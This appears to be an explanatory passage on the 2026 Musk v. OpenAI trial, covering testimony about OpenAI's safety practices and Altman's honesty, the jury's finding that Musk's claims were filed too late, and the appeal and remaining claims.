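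His most relevant testimony was about competition. He said that whoever first developed artificial general intelligence would gain a large and growing lead, so "each company individually feels it needs to be in this race". The Verge's *Sure is lucky that mentions of Grok’s safety issues got limited* quotes him as adding that companies therefore can't stop to solve the safety problem, though he thought some of their employees would like to.

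Russell's testimony gave Musk an expert explanation of why a developer might neglect safety without intending harm. But the explanation applied to every company in the race, including Musk's xAI. It also didn't depend much on profit, since a nonprofit that feared losing to Google would feel the same pressure. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that Russell had given jurors a serious way to think about the race but had not shown that OpenAI broke a particular commitment. Musk needed testimony from people who had worked at OpenAI to show that.

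### OpenAI's safety practices, from people who had seen them

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave jurors more specific evidence than Musk or Russell. She said the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra. After the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. OpenAI later broke up its AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. It let their members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

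She also said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think this model was very dangerous, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

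This evidence was useful to Musk because it linked a safety failure to Microsoft, the commercial partner he was also suing. Its value was limited because Microsoft had released the model, nobody had been hurt, and a company can reorganize its safety staff for good or bad reasons. The evidence better supports the claim that OpenAI's priorities had shifted than the claim that it had abandoned safety.

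On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell, who had just criticized the company, to say that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than xAI's. Musk had claimed the opposite in his deposition, but jurors did not hear that claim. "Speculative" was a fair description, since Campbell hadn't worked at xAI as far as the reports show, but Musk's comparison was no better informed.

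Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had sat on OpenAI's board since August 2024, answered Campbell's criticisms for the company on 12 May. KTVU listed him as Jeremy Kolter. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and said, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He listed safeguards including training models to respond correctly and monitoring how people used them after release.

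The Raine family says those two safeguards failed their son. Jurors didn't learn about that allegation, so they had no specific case to test Kolter's description against. Kolter also joined the board three months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at the center of the first families' suits, so he couldn't say from experience whether the company had rushed its release. The number of safety staff is weak evidence, because 200 people can work on safety and still be overruled on release dates.

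### The "jackass" and the race for AGI

OpenAI also used safety to attack Musk. Two of its witnesses described the February 2018 staff meeting where he announced he was leaving, and both said he had put speed ahead of caution.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled Musk saying that he would not work on safety at Tesla because the most important thing was to catch up. Brockman quoted him as saying there was "no purpose" if the sheep were dictating safety and the wolves were not. Joshua Achiam, then a new employee and now OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury on 13 May that Musk's plan had worried several people on the safety staff. Achiam said he stood up and told Musk that racing to build artificial general intelligence was unsafe. He testified that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass".

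His colleagues later gave him a small golden trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". KTVU reported that it came from Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Jurors heard about the trophy but never saw it, which Lopatto regretted.

The story undercut the idea that Musk alone had been guarding OpenAI's mission. It also showed him reacting badly to the kind of objection he later accused OpenAI of ignoring. But an insult doesn't prove that he was indifferent to safety. Achiam himself testified that Musk wanted to move fast because he feared what someone else would do with the technology. That fear is a concern about safety, though it leads to the race Russell warned of, in which each developer speeds up because it trusts itself more than the others.

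Both witnesses had a financial interest in the outcome. Brockman was a defendant with a multibillion-dollar stake. Alexandra Eynon, one of Musk's lawyers, asked Achiam what his equity was worth, and Local News Matters reported that he agreed it was more than $5 million and then more than $10 million. KTVU reported that it was over $50 million. These interests are a reason to discount their praise of OpenAI, including Achiam's testimony that it was deeply committed to safety. They are less of a reason to doubt that the exchange took place, since Achiam said 50 or 60 people were in the room.

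### Altman, the former directors and the question of honesty

Sam Altman testified on 12 May that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to fund the development of AI that was both safe and powerful, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. This directly answered Musk's theory, because if advanced AI costs more than donors will give, a nonprofit that refuses investment doesn't make the technology safer; less careful developers build it instead. The argument is reasonable, but it suits anyone who wants to raise money, and it would support almost any deal unless some limit on investors protected the mission.

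Altman described one such limit when Microsoft's lawyer questioned him. He said Microsoft could commercialize only what OpenAI itself chose to commercialize, so if OpenAI held back some research for safety reasons, Microsoft wouldn't get it either. How much protection this gives depends on whether OpenAI's leaders would hold back something valuable, so how convincing jurors found it would depend on how much they trusted those leaders.

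Altman also presented Musk's wish for control as a danger. He testified that the founders had thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence, yet Musk had wanted to start with total control of the for-profit arm. When asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk had said perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising moment". Musk answered that his control would have shrunk quickly as other investors joined.

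Molo responded by attacking Altman's honesty. He asked whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so". Molo said that former colleagues, among them the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had accused Altman of lying, including about OpenAI's safety processes. Asked whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words" and said that trust between him and the board had broken down.

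Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that day that Molo's questions were not evidence. But jurors also had testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said in a recorded deposition that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. The judge had told jurors to treat recorded depositions like live testimony.

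This was Musk's best evidence on safety, even though most of it wasn't about danger to users. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be able to stop the company from acting recklessly, but it could not do that if the chief executive misled it about which checks had been carried out. Altman said he had not tried to deceive the directors and regretted the "misunderstandings".

### The closing arguments

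In closing on 14 May, Molo told jurors that OpenAI's leaders had failed to put safety first, but his argument was mainly about money. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 12* reported that he mentioned the value of Brockman's $30 billion stake several times. He contrasted it with $100,000 that Brockman had promised to donate but never gave. Bloomberg Government reported that Molo also said the OpenAI Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mostly made grants instead of doing AI research.

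Molo had good reason to put the insiders' wealth first in his argument. Earlier in the trial he told Brockman that OpenAI's charitable mission was "to develop safe AI for the benefit of humanity". Altman and Brockman said they had wanted much the same thing, so showing that the founders cared about safety didn't prove that Musk's donations came with conditions. The insiders' wealth was easier to prove, and it supported Musk's claim that they had used a charity for their own benefit.

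OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said the OpenAI Foundation would use its assets to help artificial general intelligence "turn out well for humanity". She also asked why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit company if he believed that only an open-source nonprofit should pursue the technology.

That question damaged Musk's account of his beliefs more than his account of his donations. A donor can give money on strict terms in 2016 and run his own business on different terms in 2023. Musk might also have concluded by then that donations could not fund advanced AI, but he could hardly make that argument because it was OpenAI's defense.

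Eddy also argued that no document showed any restriction on the gifts, and that even people close to Musk did not support his story. In a video shown two days earlier, Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, had testified that he knew of no conditions on them.

Both sides also argued about why Musk had sued. Savitt told jurors in his opening statement that they were there because Musk "didn't get his way with OpenAI". In closing, Molo tried to present Musk as a man protecting a charity by saying that his side was not asking for money. Musk had said he would give any award to OpenAI's nonprofit, but the judge had already forbidden Molo to make that argument. During a break, she told him to retract the statement or drop the claim for billions of dollars. He apologized, and she told the jury that Musk was seeking damages.

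The safety testimony mattered most for credibility. Molo told jurors that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman" and could not win otherwise. He overstated this, because Musk had to prove his claims, and jurors could doubt Altman without accepting that the donations came with conditions. Savitt reminded jurors how often Musk had failed to recall important details. According to Lopatto, Eddy did not pretend that anyone in the case was especially reliable. She arranged OpenAI's documents chronologically and argued from those, so her argument could succeed even if the jury trusted neither man.

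## The verdict on the filing deadline, and the case since May 2026

The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May 2026 and finished in less than two hours. They found unanimously that Musk had brought both of his claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims in court. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that she had already begun the damages phase of the trial, which the verdict ended.

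The verdict form helps explain the speed. It had eight questions, and MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) noted before the deliberations that the ones about timing could end the jury's work early. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the jurors answered yes to questions 1 and 3, which asked whether Musk was too late to sue for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment. The form's instructions then required them to skip all the other questions. Since they only had to answer two questions about dates, the quick verdict doesn't show that they thought the rest of Musk's case was weak.

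### How the deadlines worked

A statute of limitations sets the deadline for bringing a claim. The jury had to find the cut-off date by starting from the day Musk sued and counting back the number of years the law allowed. According to Local News Matters' summary of the judge's instructions, a claim was late if Musk knew, or should have known, before that date that he could bring it.

| Claim | Date Musk sued | Period | Cut-off |
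|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI, Altman and Brockman) | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (the same defendants) | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Some coverage gets these details wrong. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives a single three-year period for the whole case, and one passage in Local News Matters puts Microsoft's cut-off in November 2022, a year too late.

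All three cut-offs fall between Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI, in March 2021, and its third, in January 2023. Musk therefore needed the third deal to be what revealed a breach. He testified that the first two hadn't troubled him because they capped what investors could earn, The Mendocino Voice reported. He thought capped investments in a charity's subsidiary were acceptable unless the caps were so high that profits were effectively unlimited. In closing, Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) dates Musk's realization to late 2022, slightly before the deal, but he would have met the deadline with either date.

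The defendants could point to several earlier events. Musk had said in his deposition that he started to suspect in 2017 that he was being swindled. Altman sent him a summary of the planned for-profit arm in 2018, and OpenAI announced it in March 2019. OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that the charity had spent Musk's donations years before the deadline. His last rent payment was in September 2020, almost a year before the earliest cut-off.

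Part of Musk's answer was that he hadn't been paying close attention. Gerrit De Vynck, a *Washington Post* reporter who covered the trial, told PBS NewsHour that Musk described himself as very busy and said he had read only the first page of some documents. That may well be true, but it's a poor defense because the test includes what he *should* have known. Musk had given $38 million, and he could have learned about the new structure by reading the summary in his inbox.

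### The post of 24 September 2020

The most memorable piece of evidence was a tweet Musk wrote on 24 September 2020. Two days earlier, OpenAI was reported to have given Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. One Twitter user complained that OpenAI was supposed to democratize the technology, and another suggested renaming it "ClosedAI". Musk joined in, writing that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

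Before showing Musk the post, Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lead lawyer, got him to acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant". Musk then said that he had meant the post when he wrote it, but that Altman had later assured him that the company was keeping to its mission and could still make its technology public. Cohen asked no further questions. His colleague Jay Jurata recalled in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that Cohen ended his closing argument with "Just remember the tweet".

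Musk wrote the post about ten months before the cut-off for the trust claim, nearly 14 months before the cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, and 22 months before the cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim. Counting from his first lawsuit, which he filed in state court on 29 February 2024, wouldn't have helped him much, because three years before that suit was the end of February 2021, still five months after the post.

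Cohen concentrated on the word "captured" because his client was Microsoft. For the claims against OpenAI, the first half of the post was probably just as damaging. Musk's lawyers had told the judge that his gifts had two fundamental terms, one of which was that OpenAI be open source, but in September 2020 he told his followers that it was doing the opposite.

His explanation still deserves some weight. People post on Twitter without consulting a lawyer, and California law can give a plaintiff more time when a defendant's false assurances persuade him not to sue. But Musk had to convince jurors that Altman's assurance was enough to make him set aside a conclusion he had stated so firmly. Microsoft invested another $2 billion six months later, still before every cut-off, and Musk didn't sue over that either.

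### Why the claim against Microsoft fell too

The jurors skipped the question on the Microsoft claim, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because no claim for breach of trust was left for Microsoft to have aided. Microsoft had relied on the 2020 post more than the other defendants, but it won without any finding on whether the post made Musk's claim against it too late. SFist (2026), citing NBC News, incorrectly wrote that the jury had dismissed this claim as late too.

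OpenAI could still have broken a trust, with Microsoft's help, even though Musk sued OpenAI too late. But it is hard to see him winning on that basis, because Microsoft's cut-off was only three months after the one for the trust claim, and the post named Microsoft. Before the verdict, Local News Matters gave several chatbots its own articles, the jury instructions and the verdict form. Claude and ChatGPT both predicted the jury would find that Musk had sued OpenAI in time but Microsoft too late. These predictions fit the way the evidence was distributed, but, as the outlet said, they deserve little weight because the chatbots had only journalists' accounts of the evidence.

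### What the jury left undecided

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's donations created a trust, whether anyone broke it, or whether OpenAI's leaders enriched themselves unjustly. They also did not decide two of OpenAI's other defenses, which were that Musk's unreasonable delay had harmed it (laches) and that he had behaved too badly in the same matter to deserve the court's help (unclean hands). OpenAI based the unclean hands defense partly on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

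The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so Law360 went too far in writing that it had "cleared" OpenAI and its executives of breaching the trust. De Vynck expected OpenAI to tell future investors that a judge had "signed off on our situation", but the judge had accepted only that finding. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, made a subtler version of the same claim. She told The American Lawyer that the timing defense and the defense on the merits largely overlapped, since both relied on evidence that Musk knew the mission would take billions of dollars and had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. She said the evidence supported the argument "and the jury agreed". But jurors could accept everything Eddy said about what Musk knew and still think that OpenAI had broken a promise to him.

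The verdict is even less informative about ChatGPT or Grok, because no question on the form concerned product safety and the judge had kept the deaths linked to ChatGPT and the sexual images made with Grok out of the testimony. Law360 reported that some jurors submitted questions about safety, but that Gonzalez Rogers refused to let the lawyers respond.

Testimony about safety could still have affected the timing question indirectly, because the answer depended heavily on whether jurors believed Musk. He had to persuade them that Altman's reassurance was real and that the 2019 and 2021 deals had looked harmless to him. They had heard him dismiss OpenAI's safety documents without showing that he had read them, and concede that he had overstated his donations. A juror who found him careless or unreliable on those points had less reason to take his word about 2020.

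Molo's attack on Altman's honesty could have helped Musk on the filing deadline. If Altman misled his own board, as former directors said, he might also have misled a donor who asked whether OpenAI was still on mission. The verdict form recorded no reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors rejected Musk's account of the reassurance or believed it and thought he should have sued anyway.

### How the two sides reacted

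Goldman reported that OpenAI's lawyers cheered and clapped. William Savitt said his clients were happy with the outcome, though it didn't settle whether they had remained true to their mission. He described the case as the work of a competitor who hadn't got his way. Microsoft said the facts and the timeline "have long been clear".

Molo called the decision "technical" but said he respected it. Musk was much angrier. In a post covered by the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". (The article mistakenly calls the civil jury a grand jury.) Law360 quotes the rest of his complaint, that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and the only question was "WHEN they did it". The jury instead had to decide when Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue.

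He was correct that nobody had ruled on the merits. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, made much the same point to Local News Matters, saying, "The whole thing ended on a calendar." But the deadline is more than a "technicality". Filing deadlines exist because memories fade and because people make plans on the assumption that old disputes are over. By the time Musk sued, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. If he had sued in 2020, a court could have dealt with OpenAI's structure before most of that money arrived.

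Musk also attacked the judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him calling her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". He said her decision would let people plunder a charity if they could "keep the looting quiet for a few years". The fig leaf accusation fits poorly with the record, because OpenAI had asked her in January to end the case before trial, partly by arguing that Musk had sued too late, and she had sent that question to the jury.

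The second accusation doesn't account for how the deadline worked. If OpenAI had kept its conduct secret and Musk had no reason to suspect it, the filing period would not have started. He lost because the jury found that he had enough information to sue in time. A better, related objection is that a donor who notices early signs of trouble and accepts an assurance that all is well may lose the right to sue before the worst happens. State attorneys general also supervise charities, and Musk's delay doesn't stop them from acting, though California's and Delaware's had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring.

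### The promised appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Normally a party must wait to appeal until the trial court has finished the whole case, and Gonzalez Rogers had postponed the antitrust and other claims in 2025. Molo therefore planned to ask her for permission to appeal early. By 22 May Musk had made that request and OpenAI had opposed it, according to The American Lawyer.

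Press coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to report a ruling on the request, a notice of appeal in this case, or the brief written ruling the judge promised on the day of the verdict. The court's docket would show whether any of the three has been filed. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports a notice of appeal in July, but that appeal is in xAI's separate suit over trade secrets.

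Any appeal would start at a disadvantage because what Musk knew, and when, is a question of fact. Since the jury was advisory, an appeals court would review the judge's own finding, and under Civil Rule 52 it may overturn that finding only if it is "clearly erroneous". Gonzalez Rogers seemed to have this in mind when she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

A legal argument would have a better chance. Musk could argue that the 2023 deal was a separate breach, so his claim over it could not have been late, whatever he knew in 2020. California courts sometimes allow a new breach of a continuing duty its own filing period. OpenAI would presumably reply that the 2023 deal just continued the change he had complained about years earlier. Molo said there were strong grounds for an appeal, but the reports of his remarks don't list them.

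Neither Molo nor Musk is reported to have cited the limits on safety evidence as a ground for appeal. Those limits would be a weak basis for reversing this verdict, because an appeals court normally disregards an evidence error that did not affect the result. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after all three cut-offs, so the chatbot's effects on users could not show what Musk knew in August 2021 or August 2022. Stuart Russell's views on extinction could not show that either. The limits would matter again only if Musk got the finding on timing overturned for some other reason and won a new trial.

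### The claims that remain

In late May OpenAI's motion to dismiss Musk's remaining claims was still pending. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the rest of the dispute. The talks cover the antitrust claims, any other claims and counterclaims, and everything without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

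OpenAI's counterclaims predate the remark about suicide. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss them in August 2025, a month before the deposition, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). OpenAI accuses Musk of trying to damage its ability to raise money through "misleading" attacks in the media and a "sham bid" for its assets. (The article gives the bid as $97.3 million, but Musk's consortium offered about $97 billion.) In the same order, she permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, including two for racketeering.

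Musk answered the counterclaims on 10 August 2026, responding to 127 allegations. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reported that he denied having been "incensed" when he left OpenAI's board in 2018. He also pleaded unclean hands, a defense that OpenAI had raised against him and the jury had skipped.

Musk's statements about ChatGPT could most easily come up again in the counterclaims. His deposition answer is probably protected from later suits, since California law generally protects what people say in court proceedings. Being in a lawsuit at the time does not by itself give his January 2026 posts on X the same protection, and telling the public to keep their loved ones off ChatGPT resembles the attacks OpenAI complains about. But OpenAI would have good reason not to raise those posts, because to prove them misleading it might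 have to litigate whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, and Musk's lawyers would be free to argue that it did.
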